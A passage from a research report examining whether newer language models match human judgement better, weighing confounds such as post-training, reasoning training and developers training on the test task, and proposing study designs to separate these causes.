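Here n is the number of models, σ is the variation the regression leaves unexplained, and s is the standard deviation of the predictor, such as release date. R² is the share of that predictor's variation that the other predictors account for. The fraction 1 / (1 − R²) is the variance inflation factor. If date and size correlate at 0.5, the factor is 1.33 and the interval is 15% wider than it would be with unrelated predictors. At a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5.3 and the interval is 2.3 times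 as wide.

Overlap between predictors doesn't seem to be the main problem in Takemoto's data. Adding date to the regression left the standard error for size at 0.014, and adding reasoning left the standard error for date at 0.023. If these predictors overlapped heavily, the standard errors should have grown.

The narrow range of dates probably matters more. Because 95% of the models are from 2024 and 2025, s is small, and the standard error is inversely proportional to s. The same number of models spread over twice the period would give an interval about half as wide. That would help only if progress were steady over the longer period, and a straight line would only crudely describe progress from GPT-3 to today's reasoning models.

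On paper, a regression could separate the effect of release year from that of closed weights in the highlight study with only a modest loss of precision. In its panel of 18 models, the two correlate at about 0.51, going by the number of models of each kind. That gives a variance inflation factor of 1.35, so adjusting for closed weights would widen the interval for year by only about 16%.

The regression would have to assume that a year of progress has the same effect for open and closed models. The panel can barely test this because it has only one closed model from 2024 and one open model from 2026, the low-scoring Granite. The regression's estimate and interval would both depend heavily on whether those two models are typical of their kind.

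## The part played by post-training

A regression can adjust only for measured differences, and nobody has a good measure of how a developer post-trained a model. Comparing a base model with the assistant built from it avoids this problem, because the two share their size, architecture and pretraining. If one agrees more with human judgement, the reason must be either post-training or how the researchers questioned the models.

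### What the paired comparison holds fixed

It is hard to question both models in the same way. Developers train assistants on text in a chat template, with markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, but they train base models mostly on ordinary text. If each model gets its usual format, the pair differs in format as well as in training, while using the same format for both puts one of them at a disadvantage.

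In Shapira and colleagues' multi-round games, base models won 9.7 times as many comparisons as post-trained models when each had its usual format, 5.0 times as many when both had plain text, and 5.3 times as many when both had the chat template. The difference in format may explain some of the margin, but not why base models won.

The comparison measures the combined effect of all the stages of post-training, and it requires a published base model. All 120 of Shapira and colleagues' pairs have open weights, but most of the 2026 models in the highlight panel are closed, so nobody outside the vendors can run the comparison on them.

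### A small but consistent loss

Psych-201, the dataset that Binz and colleagues assembled, contains 25.9 million responses, about 125 per participant. Each entry is a transcript of one person's session, including the instructions, the material shown and every response. In one experiment, people pressed one key for real English words and another for invented ones. A participant in the published sample correctly rejected "bunkpunk" but then rejected "seaplane", a real word. To predict people well, a model has to assign some probability to mistakes like this.

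Binz and colleagues scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood on participants they had set aside for testing. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, scored 1.557, which corresponds to giving a typical human response a probability of about 21%. To measure the effect of post-training, they calculated Cohen's d for each experiment and then averaged over experiments:

d = (mean score of the post-trained model − mean score of the base model) / standard deviation of the scores

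Lower scores are better, so a positive d means post-training made the predictions worse. Across the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families, the average d was 0.11 for instruction tuning, 0.14 for training to reason and 0.07 for training to process images.

These effects are small. If the scores followed a bell curve, a d of 0.11 would mean that a random score from the instruction-tuned model is worse than a random score from the base model about 53% of the time. But the base model did better in almost every direct comparison, across families and sizes, so the difference is unlikely to be noise.

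The format doesn't explain the loss either. The main results use no chat template, because adding one made the instruction-tuned models' predictions worse, most of all in the Qwen3 family. The published loss therefore probably understates the loss in ordinary use.

The loss also varies by subject. The Decoder's *Making AI chatbots helpful weakens their ability to simulate human behavior*, a news report on the study, gives average losses of 0.06 for economic games, 0.12 for reasoning and 0.18 for psycholinguistics, the study of how people process language. Binz and colleagues suggest that base models do well on language tasks because they are models of human language. People use shortcuts and show biases in reasoning tasks, and training a model to give correct answers may remove these from its predictions.

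Binz and colleagues added details about the participant to the prompt, such as age, nationality, education and questionnaire results, but this had almost no effect on how well the model matched human behaviour, with d ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. The effect was no larger in experiments on development, where age is known to matter. Post-training can improve the match when it targets human behaviour, as it did for Centaur, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments.

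### How two opposite trends can look like no trend

Binz and colleagues also followed Alibaba's Qwen models over four generations. The base models predicted people better with each generation, but the average loss from instruction tuning grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5.

A study that tested only the assistants would measure the base models' gain minus this loss. The published results don't give that difference, because they report the gain in log-likelihood and the loss as d. The table below combines the published losses with three invented rates of improvement for the base models, on the assumption that the losses can be subtracted from the gains. It compares each assistant with the Qwen2 base model, and positive figures mean that the assistant matches people more closely.

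| Invented gain of the base models per generation | Qwen2 assistant | Qwen2.5 assistant | Qwen3 assistant | Qwen3.5 assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.09 | −0.10 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | +0.01 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| 0.10 | −0.02 | +0.06 | +0.07 | +0.14 |

The assistants' scores in the middle row are almost flat across four generations. A researcher who saw only those scores might conclude that nothing relevant had changed, although pretraining had steadily improved the match and post-training had removed the improvement. Comparing only two generations could show a small rise or a small fall, depending on which two were chosen.

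The top and bottom rows have the same losses from post-training, yet the assistants get worse in one and better in the other. An improvement among assistants therefore doesn't show that post-training is making models more like people. Pretraining may just be adding agreement with human judgement faster than post-training removes it.

This evidence comes from one vendor's models, and 0.09 of the 0.14 total increase in the loss came in one step, from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. That looks more like a particular change at Alibaba than a steady trend across the industry. Qwen3 was the first generation in which Alibaba trained a single model to answer both with and without written reasoning, which may have contributed.

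The mix of sizes could also have affected the averages, because Alibaba has released no large base models for the latest generations. In Shapira and colleagues' games, the advantage of base models grew with size. In bargaining, for example, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models below 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. If the same holds in Psych-201, the absence of large models would make the loss in recent generations look smaller than it is, so it wouldn't explain why the loss grew.

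Some of the growth from 0.02 to 0.16 could also come from newer assistants being more confident, rather than from a change in which answers they favour. Binz and colleagues' accuracy check showed that more uniform answers don't explain the whole loss, but they ran it on the three main families and not across Qwen's generations.

### The version of GPT-3 that made human mistakes

Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen (2024), in *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like*, reached the opposite conclusion. They compared the original GPT-3 with an instruction-tuned version and a version trained on human feedback, using tasks on verb agreement, the acceptability of sentences and knowledge about events. The version trained on human feedback was the most like people, even in its mistakes, and its uncertainty closely followed how much people differed.

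*LLMs highlight the importance of interaction in human language learning* (Kristensen-McLachlan, Contreras Kallens and Christiansen, 2025), a later paper by the same three researchers, describes the verb experiment in more detail. The models had to continue sentences with "is" or "are". After a phrase such as "the dog with the cats", people sometimes choose "are" because the nearest noun is plural. The original GPT-3 chose the right verb in 97% of these sentences, while the version trained on human feedback did so in 28%. People also found this type the hardest. Across nine types of sentence, the correlation with human accuracy was 0.86 for the version trained on human feedback and −0.04 for the original.

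The two models differ in more than human feedback, though. According to Microsoft's *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, which cites OpenAI's index, the version trained on human feedback belongs to the GPT-3.5 series. OpenAI trained that series on a mixture of text and code, and its base model is code-davinci-002. Kristensen-McLachlan and colleagues compared this version with davinci, an earlier base model, so the gain could come from different pretraining. They say only that human feedback is "seemingly" the main difference, and they call their results preliminary.

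The choice of score could also reverse the result. Before calculating the correlation, the researchers rescaled each set of accuracies so that the easiest type of sentence scored 1 and the hardest 0. The correlation shows whether the same sentences are hard for a model and for people, but not whether both make mistakes equally often. Suppose we treat each model's accuracy on the hardest type as the probability it gave to the right verb. If people got more than about 72% of those sentences right, the original GPT-3 would have the better log-likelihood on them, despite its overall correlation of −0.04. The published account gives human accuracy only after rescaling, so we can't tell which model would have the better log-likelihood.

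Differences in the prompts might explain the conflict. The GPT-3 models received the instructions and part of one sentence, with no examples. The original model did badly even on sentences such as "the dogs who ate the cakes", where both nouns are plural and neither should mislead it, so it may simply have been bad at following the instructions. In Psych-201, the prompt includes the participant's earlier responses, so a base model can pick up the format of the task and some of that person's habits. The subject matter doesn't explain the conflict, because Psych-201 shows the largest loss on language tasks.

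Older post-training methods may also have done less damage. The version trained on human feedback dates from 2022, and Qwen2, from 2024, lost only 0.02. But *Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models*, a study from the same period as the GPT-3 models, is evidence against this as a general rule.

*Psychometric Predictive Power of Large Language Models* (2023) tested how well surprisal from base and instruction-tuned models predicts human reading times. The instruction-tuned models often did worse, and even with helpful prompts they did worse than smaller base models. Reading times are a useful test because a base model only has to assign probabilities to ordinary text, so it doesn't matter how well it follows instructions. Larger models also tend to predict reading times less well, so a comparison of tuned models across sizes would mix the effects of tuning and size.

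### Whether the model can see what people did before

Shapira and colleagues have better evidence that earlier responses matter, because they can compare rounds of the same game. The table shows how many comparisons each kind of model won.

| Game | Round 1, base | Round 1, post-trained | Later rounds, base | Later rounds, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 32 | 61 | 82 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 33 | 39 | 56 | 1 |
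| Persuasion | 23 | 30 | 31 | 8 |

Post-trained models won more often in the first round and base models in the later ones. Shapira and colleagues think this is because people's behaviour changes. People making a single decision often do roughly what theory recommends, but after a few rounds they retaliate, return favours and respond to reputations. Post-training rewards answers that raters approve of, so it should help with the first kind of behaviour and hurt with the second.

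They also tested this explanation on one-shot games, using the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, compared with an average of 0.41 for the post-trained models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. Post-training had moved the predictions closer to the equilibrium and, in these games, closer to people's choices. This result also suggests that post-training doesn't simply make models worse at everything, since the post-trained models would then have predicted people's choices less well than the base models in one-shot games too.

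A simpler explanation also fits the same table. Base models are good at continuing patterns, and from the second round on, the earlier rounds give them one. Both explanations could be true, and both would help explain why base models do so well on Psych-201, where most responses come after many others from the same person. Scoring only the first response in each session would show whether the loss shrinks or reverses without that history.

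The contrast between single and repeated decisions may also explain why Psych-201 shows such a small loss for economic games. The dataset includes material from the same research as Shapira and colleagues' repeated games, where base models won easily, and their one-shot games, where post-trained models won. The average loss of 0.06 may therefore combine a large loss on repeated games with a gain on one-shot games.

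Hu and colleagues found that instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where most people give the same answer and made them worse where people are divided. Their explanation is that tuned models follow instructions better, which helps, but also concentrate their predictions on fewer answers, which hurts. Whether a new assistant looks more or less human than its predecessor could therefore depend on the benchmark's share of divisive questions.

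### Tracing a change to one training stage

A few developers release the versions of a model that come between the base model and the finished assistant. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, used these versions to find out when answers change. The models judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. This task measures accuracy rather than agreement with people, so it bears on the report's question only indirectly.

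Laubrock tested six base models (4 to 12 billion parameters) and their post-trained versions on three collections of texts, giving both versions of each model the same plain prompt. The score was sensitivity (d′), which is zero if a model can't tell human texts from AI texts and negative if it tends to rate the human texts as more AI-like. Post-training lowered d′ in 14 of 18 comparisons, by an average of 0.34 (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56).

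For summaries of textbook chapters, the scores can be converted into the chance that a model rates a random AI text as more AI-like than a random human one:

| Stage | OLMo 2 7B | Apertus 1.5 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47% | 62% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 36% | 49% |
| Finished assistant | 38% | 49% |

Almost all of the change came during supervised fine-tuning rather than later stages such as training on preferences. There were exceptions on other texts. One version of OLMo 3 declined on chat messages only when its developer trained it on preferences, and Apertus showed no clear change on newspaper articles at any stage. Still, it would be a mistake to assume that human feedback caused a loss found in a paired comparison.

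The result also depends on the prompt. Moving the question from after the text to before it changed the measured effect of post-training by 0.30 on average, which is large compared with the effect's average size of 0.43. Only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decline with all three prompts that Laubrock tried.

The models still had the information they needed after post-training. Laubrock trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity, and these could separate human from AI texts well both before and after post-training. Post-training mainly changed how the models used that information to answer. It can also improve the answers. Several base models did badly when asked whether negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", were true, although their internal activity distinguished true from false almost perfectly. Post-training corrected their answers.

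Post-training also made the answers more extreme. Among texts of the same kind, the standard deviation of a model's log-odds ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 for base models and from 0.61 to 2.89 for post-trained ones. Log-likelihood would penalize the more extreme answers wherever they were wrong.

In the most tightly controlled part of the study, Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 conversations, with or without 1,994 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news texts. Adding these examples, which made up about 9% of the training data, improved the model's answers on newspaper articles and textbook summaries but pushed its answers on chat messages in the wrong direction. If such a small addition can have opposite effects on different texts, two assistants of the same size and generation could easily differ because of something undisclosed in their training data.

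### Reasoning on and off

The effect of reasoning is easier to test in models that can switch it on and off, because both settings use the same parameters. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) used this switch in a study of emotional support that covers 49 models released over 24 months. Each model held short conversations with GPT-5.5, which played a person in distress, and other models rated the replies from 1 to 10 on nine qualities.

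Since the judges are models, these scores show how language models rate each other's support. When Huang and colleagues applied the ratings to real support conversations, the correlation with the participants' own ratings was about 0.40, and only 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. The scores are at best weak evidence of what a person in distress would think of the replies.

In an earlier comparison, three reasoning models scored 1.9 to 2.7 points lower than chat models from the same vendors on advice restraint, which means not rushing to give advice when someone wants to be heard. Reasoning may make models worse listeners, but age could also explain the gap in two of the three pairs, because OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 were older than the chat models they were compared with, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2.

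When Huang and colleagues switched reasoning on and off within 11 models, none got significantly worse with reasoning and three got significantly better. The average change was +0.17, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to +0.57, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with a typical drop of two points. The team withdrew its earlier conclusion.

This is compatible with the loss of 0.14 that Binz and colleagues found for reasoning models. Switching reasoning on or off leaves a model's training unchanged, so the comparison measures only the effect of writing out steps before answering. Binz and colleagues measured the effect of the training, and they scored each response directly, without letting the model write out steps first. Reasoning training could make a model worse at predicting people even if the model does better with reasoning switched on. A panel that compares reasoning models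 with other models mixes the two effects.

### A fall that the average hid

On advice restraint, GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 (95% interval 1.67 to 3.17). The average of all nine qualities fell by only 0.32. Each quality makes up one ninth of the average, so the 2.44-point fall lowered it by only 0.27. Judged by the average alone, the two models would have seemed about equally good at emotional support.

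Instructing GPT-5 to reflect and validate, and to give advice only when asked, raised its score by 3.46 points, which put it above GPT-4.1's score without the instruction. Two judges from other vendors measured smaller gains of 1.67 and 1.50 points. GPT-5 could evidently withhold advice but didn't by default. This resembles Laubrock's finding that a model can have the information it needs without using it in its answers. A small change to the prompt can therefore matter as much as a change of generation.

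Huang and colleagues hypothesize that training for helpfulness went too far in GPT-5. They also found that among 15 Qwen models, generation predicted the quality of emotional support better than size did (rank correlations of 0.80 and 0.57), which they attribute to better post-training. But Alibaba also changed the pretraining between generations, and the study included no base models to separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

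The Qwen results also depend heavily on who does the judging. Instruction tuning increasingly damaged Qwen's predictions of human behaviour, but over roughly the same generations, other language models gave Qwen's assistants better ratings for emotional support. These findings are compatible because a good listener doesn't have to behave like a typical participant in an experiment. OpenAI has released no base models for GPT-4.1 or GPT-5, so outsiders can't check whether post-training caused the fall in advice restraint.

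## The part played by training for the test

Laubrock's experiment showed that about 2,000 examples of a task can change how a model responds to it. Developers know which benchmarks people will use to judge their models, and they often add similar material to the training data. A newer model may therefore score higher mainly because its training prepared it for the test.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this "training on the test task". Unlike leakage, where the test's own questions end up in the training data and which developers try to prevent, it is a legitimate choice. For example, a developer that wants a model to answer multiple-choice questions can reasonably train it on them. The developers of Qwen and OLMo 1.7 put examples of instructions and answers into pretraining, and Google and Meta chose the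 data for Gemma and Llama 3 partly by checking which mixtures did well on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a more direct method, in which a classifier scores documents by how closely they resemble benchmark examples and the developer keeps the top 10% of the text.

Checks for leakage can find copied or reworded test questions, but they don't detect training on thousands of new questions of the same type. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for example, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for shared passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning.

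### Equal preparation for 56 models

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. They split the models into older and newer groups at November 2023 because developers' technical reports began to mention training for the test at about that time. Moving the split by two months in either direction did not change the conclusion.

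They compared models at equal pretraining compute, which they estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens. By this formula, Llama 3 8B, which trained on 15 trillion tokens, used nearly as much compute as Llama 2 70B, which trained on 2 trillion. Matching on compute therefore takes account of longer training. The regression is:

A = α max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy on the benchmark.
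- C is its pretraining compute.
- cₑ is the value of log C at which models start to do better than guessing, and α is how fast accuracy rises after that.
- N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones.
- θ is the average lead of the newer models at equal compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% when a question has four options.
- ε is random noise.

The newer models led by 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 points on GSM8K. The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same material, either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 maths problems. Both gaps fell to about half a point, and on MMLU the older models were now slightly ahead.

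The older models gained far more from this fine-tuning than the newer ones, as we would expect if developers had already prepared the newer ones for the test. Before fine-tuning, the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterwards, their accuracy rose with compute much as that of Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

The fine-tuning settings might have suited older models better. To test this, the researchers gave each newer model the learning rate that worked best for it on MMLU and left the older models' settings unchanged. The gap moved only from −0.5 to +0.5 points. They also repeated the main experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, and the gaps shrank from 6.3 to 0.1 points on MMLU and from 15.4 to 2.7 on GSM8K.

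### Making the gap appear and disappear

If training for the test explains the newer models' lead, then training only some of the older models for it should create a similar lead. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with the originals. The copies led by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K, slightly more than the newer models had. This makes sense because every copy had been trained for the test, while some of the newer models may not have been. Fine-tuning both the copies and the originals then reduced the gaps to 0.6 points.

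They also changed the format of the questions. ARC (school science questions) and HellaSwag (common sense) normally use a "cloze" format. Without showing the model a list of options, the researchers compute the probability the model assigns to each possible answer as a continuation of the question, and count the most probable as its choice. Newer models had no clear lead in this format, but they had a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked the model to pick one.

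| Benchmark and format | Gap between newer and older models, in points | Gap after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, multiple choice | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| MMLU, cloze | 0.8 | |
| ARC, cloze | 0.1 | |
| ARC, multiple choice | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, cloze | 1.2 | |
| HellaSwag, multiple choice | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU Pro, ten options | 3.6 | 2.4 |

The table doesn't show the direction of the gaps, because most of the small ones are indistinguishable from zero. The same questions produce a gap in one format but not the other, so newer models probably did better because they had learned to handle multiple choice, not because they knew more. Leaked questions are also an unlikely explanation, since a model that had memorised the answers should have done somewhat better in both formats.

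MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, is an exception because a significant gap remained after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning questions mostly had four options and MMLU Pro has ten, so the fine-tuning may not have matched the test. When the researchers cut MMLU Pro to four options, the remaining gap fell to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. Some of the original gap could still reflect real progress. A gap that remains after equal fine-tuning is therefore hard to interpret unless the fine-tuning closely resembles the test.

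### The assumptions behind the causal claim

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models scored higher at equal compute mainly because they had trained more on the test task. In their causal diagram, a model's training date affects its compute, both affect how much it trains on the test task, and all three affect its accuracy. Nobody can observe how much a model trained on the test task, but the researchers can equalize this amount by fine-tuning every model.

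This works only if fine-tuning after pretraining has much the same effect as mixing similar material into pretraining. There must also be a point beyond which more preparation makes no difference, and the fine-tuning must bring every model to it. Otherwise, models that started with more preparation would still be ahead. The analysis also assumes that the effects of date and preparation add up, so that the same preparation raises any model's score by the same number of points.

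There is some evidence for the first two. A classifier given only compute and MMLU accuracy distinguished newer models from older ones 65% of the time, but only 52% of the time once the older ones had been fine-tuned (guessing would give 50%). The older models also caught up after fine-tuning, which should not have happened if the fine-tuning had fallen well short of saturation.

The estimates are too imprecise to establish that the gap vanished entirely. The effect of training date that does not pass through test-task training is −0.4 points on MMLU (standard error 0.9) and 0.0 on GSM8K (standard error 3.2). The 95% interval for GSM8K therefore runs from about −6 to +6 points, so newer models could still have an advantage of up to 6 points there, about a third of the original gap.

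Test-task training is a mediator in this diagram because newer models score higher *through* it, although the term used in the paper's title is "confounds". Removing its effect, like removing the effect of reasoning in Takemoto's regressions, makes sense for someone who wants to know whether developers have found better ways to turn compute into general ability, but not for someone choosing between two released models.

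### What preparation for human agreement would look like

The questions in MMLU and GSM8K have right answers, while studies of agreement score models against what people chose. The equivalent of training on the test task would therefore be training on material from which a model can learn what people choose.

The most obvious example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on preference ratings and so gives it practice at something close to the MT-Bench task. This kind of preparation may have become less prominent. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that developers of early chat models, such as Llama 2 Chat, aimed mainly at human preference, while later developers aimed more at benchmark scores. That could help explain why Norman and colleagues found progress in recognising correct answers but not in matching experts' preferences, though the models they compared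 differed in many other ways.

Annotation guidelines could have a similar effect. If annotators follow a written guide and a later model has trained on that guide, the model has learned the rules behind the labels without seeing any of the labelled items.

Published human responses make it harder to distinguish training on the task from leakage. The leaked answer to a maths problem is a single number, whereas any article reporting that most people would spare the young over the old gives away part of the answer to the Moral Machine. Newer models have had more opportunity to train on such articles. Still, some recent models evidently didn't reproduce findings they may have been trained on. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, preferred to save the smaller group, unlike most people.

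The reader highlights are harder to prepare for, because few people publish lists of which sentences they marked. But the task requires an unusual format, a ranking of every sentence in the document, and half of the arms failed at it at least once. A newer model with more practice at long, structured outputs would fail less often and so agree with readers more, even if it had no better idea of what readers mark. This effect resembles the multiple-choice result and could explain part of the rise from 2024 to 2026, but nobody has measured how much.

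### Centaur

Training on human responses can clearly raise agreement. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned on Psych-101, the predecessor of Psych-201. Psych-101 contains 10.7 million choices by more than 60,000 people in 160 experiments. Centaur was trained to predict only the participants' responses, not the instructions or other text around them.

Binz and colleagues tested Centaur on experiments that were not in its training data. It predicted people better, with an average d of 0.28 (standard error 0.10, 95% interval about 0.08 to 0.48). The loss from instruction tuning grew by 0.14 over four generations of Qwen. The two figures come from different sets of experiments, but they suggest that a developer could reverse a trend of that size by adding enough behavioural data to post-training. Outsiders would see only that the new model agreed with people more.

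Training for the test can help a smaller model too. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025) reports on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on 2.9 million responses from 210 experiments. Its predicted distributions of answers were 13% closer to people's than GPT-4o's were.

It's less clear what Centaur learned. Critics found that in some experiments it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or showed it only the participant's earlier choices. That would suggest it learned how people's choices tend to follow one another rather than how people respond to the task.

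Oh and Gobet (2026) tested this more widely in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, using 27 experiments and eight smaller models trained in the same way. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over guessing. When the researchers replaced what participants had seen with placeholders such as "a shape", the models did worse than guessing. So these models depend on the content of the task, although Centaur could differ.

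### The same fine-tuning on human choices

No published study seems to have used equal fine-tuning to compare older and newer models on agreement with people. Oh and Gobet come closest, but they were interested in size. They gave 14 base models, from 135 million to 14 billion parameters, the same training on Psych-101 and scored them before and after. The table shows how much a tenfold increase in size improved the average negative log-likelihood in the two families they focused on:

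| Models and test | Benefit of size before fine-tuning | Benefit of size after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, new people in the same experiments | 0.062 | 0.014 |
| Llama 3, new people in the same experiments | 0.177 | 0.026 |
| Qwen3, new experiments | 0.118 | 0.104 |
| Llama 3, new experiments | 0.204 | 0.172 |

Fine-tuning removed about 80% of the benefit of size in experiments that the models had trained on, but only about 15% in new experiments. A study of generations could easily run into the same problem. A researcher who fine-tuned on data very close to the test might conclude that newer models had no real advantage, while one who tested on new tasks might find that most of the advantage remained.

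Human agreement has a ceiling, so if the gap between old and new models disappears, the result is harder to interpret than it was for MMLU. After fine-tuning, accuracy on MMLU still rose steadily with compute, so the models had room to differ. On Psych-101, the eight Qwen3 and Llama 3 models all scored between 0.509 and 0.537, as did the much larger Centaur, and Oh and Gobet compare this narrow range to a ceiling. If old and new models reached the same score on such a test, they might have become equally well prepared, or there might have been nothing left to predict.

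Oh and Gobet's results include one comparison between models of equal size from different years. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and Qwen3 8B, from 2025, both scored 0.32 before fine-tuning and 0.48 after, so there was no gap for the adjustment to remove. But this is only one pair of models, and they came from different vendors and were trained on different amounts of text. In the other two families, SmolLM and OLMo, the larger model was also newer and could take in more text at once, so Oh and Gobet left both families out of their main analysis of size.

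### Limits of equal fine-tuning

Researchers normally need a model's weights to fine-tune it. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) acknowledge that some commercial vendors make fine-tuning difficult and argue that they should make it easier. Until they do, researchers can't use the method to learn much about the rise in the highlight study, because Granite is the study's only open model from 2026.

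Testing models after equal fine-tuning also measures something different from an ordinary test. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned 61 models separately for each of 24 benchmarks and found that the model rankings then agreed much more closely across benchmarks (the average rank correlation rose from 0.52 to 0.76). They describe the result as a measure of a model's "potential" and recommend ordinary testing for judging whether a model is ready to use. Potential should therefore matter to a publisher only if it plans to train a model on its own readers' highlights rather than use the model as released.

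The adjustment can erase the effect a researcher wants to study. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, compared a base model for mathematics with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. As released, the fine-tuned versions scored an average of 27 points higher, but almost all of that lead disappeared once every model had received the same preparation. Giving every model the same fine-tuning on human responses might similarly hide the loss of agreement that Binz and colleagues found after post-training, but that loss would still affect anyone using the released assistant.

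The choice of fine-tuning data also affects results. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several sources, its accuracy on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16% between sources. A researcher using human responses would also have to choose whose to use, and a model trained on one group's responses might agree less with another group.

Wang and Heckel offer a method that doesn't need a training set. It trains the model on a single labelled example, then on the unlabelled test questions, where it rewards the answer the model gives most often. This works for maths, where the most common answer is often right. It would be a poor choice for questions on which people disagree. If a model's answers split 70 to 30, matching the split among people, the method would push it towards always giving the majority answer.

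## Comparisons that could separate the causes

Giving released models the same fine-tuning removes a difference between them. Researchers can also avoid some differences by choosing carefully which models to compare. The options range from a broad panel that leaves several causes confounded to a narrow experiment that isolates one cause in a few models.

### A panel with every combination

Nakayashiki and Watanabe write that a panel balanced on generation would settle whether their trend comes from generation or from size and weight regime. Such a panel would contain every combination of year, size tier and weight regime in equal numbers. Three years, three tiers and two weight regimes make 18 combinations, so a panel as large as theirs could include one model of each.

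Each year would then have the same mix of models, so the 2026 average could no longer rise just because that year had more closed frontier models. With several models of each kind, the panel could also test whether open and closed models improve at the same rate. A regression on the existing panel has to assume that they do.

A balanced panel would still not identify the cause, because two models in the same size tier, both with open or both with closed weights, can differ in training data and post-training, and vendors change both from year to year. If the 2026 models agreed more with readers in every tier, the reason could be better pretraining data, more practice at ranking or more consistent answers. The panel would show whether newer models agree more with readers than older models of roughly similar size and access. It would be less informative about the models on offer, because it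 counts every kind of model equally, however many people use it.

The size tiers are also hard to define. If "frontier" means the most capable models of the day, the frontier models of 2026 may be much larger than those of 2024, so the panel may not hold size fixed. If it means a fixed number of parameters, the top tier may contain no 2024 models, and outsiders can't place most closed models in any tier. A balanced panel would still be well worth having, because it would show whether the make-up of the original panel produced the rise.

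### Successors of equal size from one vendor

A narrower design compares a model with its successor from the same vendor at the same size, as bin Ahmad and Takemoto did for several lines of open models. This controls for vendor, parameter count and whether the weights are open. It can't separate the effects of the vendor's other changes, which usually include the amount and choice of training text and the post-training.

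Successor pairs also give a stricter like-for-like comparison than a balanced panel does, because the two models match in parameter count and not just in tier. This only works when the vendor publishes parameter counts, which OpenAI doesn't do for its GPT-5 models.

One pair is weak evidence about other vendors, so a study needs pairs from many of them. A model's successor also often comes out within months, which leaves little time for agreement to change. Pairing models released two years apart would help, but fewer vendors have kept releasing models of the same size for that long.

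### Saved checkpoints from an open family

A few developers publish their training data along with checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Two successive checkpoints differ only in the training between them, so if agreement with people changes from one to the next, that training caused it, at least in that model.

Comparing successive training stages of one model is the only one of the three designs that directly tests which change raised agreement. Laubrock used it to find the stage at which models got worse at recognising AI text. A study of agreement could score the base model, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the finished assistant against the same human data. Each stage still combines several factors, such as the amount and kind of text the developer used.

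Comparing two generations of an open family mixes the causes again, because the newer assistant has both a new base model and new post-training. If the developer has published enough detail, researchers can separate the two by applying each generation's post-training to each base model. Here is an invented result, in excess agreement with readers:

| | Old post-training | New post-training |
|---|---|---|
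| Old base model | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| New base model | 0.034 | 0.026 |

The vendor's two releases would score 0.020 and 0.026, a rise of 0.006. The new base model raises the score by 0.014 with the old post-training and by 0.010 with the new. The new post-training lowers it by 0.004 on the old base model and by 0.008 on the new one. Pretraining therefore caused the rise and post-training cancelled part of it, but neither effect has a single size, because each depends on which version of the other is used.

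The drawback is that the answer applies only to the family in the experiment. If better pretraining data raised agreement in one open family, the same explanation would be more plausible for GPT or Claude, but OpenAI and Anthropic may have changed something else.

### How many models a comparison needs

A balanced panel or a set of successor pairs also has to be large enough. For two separate groups of models, the usual formula for the number needed in each group is:

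n = 2 (z₁ + z₂)² σ² / δ²

Here δ is the difference the researcher wants to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of scores among models of the same generation. For a test with a 5% chance of finding a difference where none exists, z₁ is 1.96. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of size δ (80% power), z₂ is 0.84.

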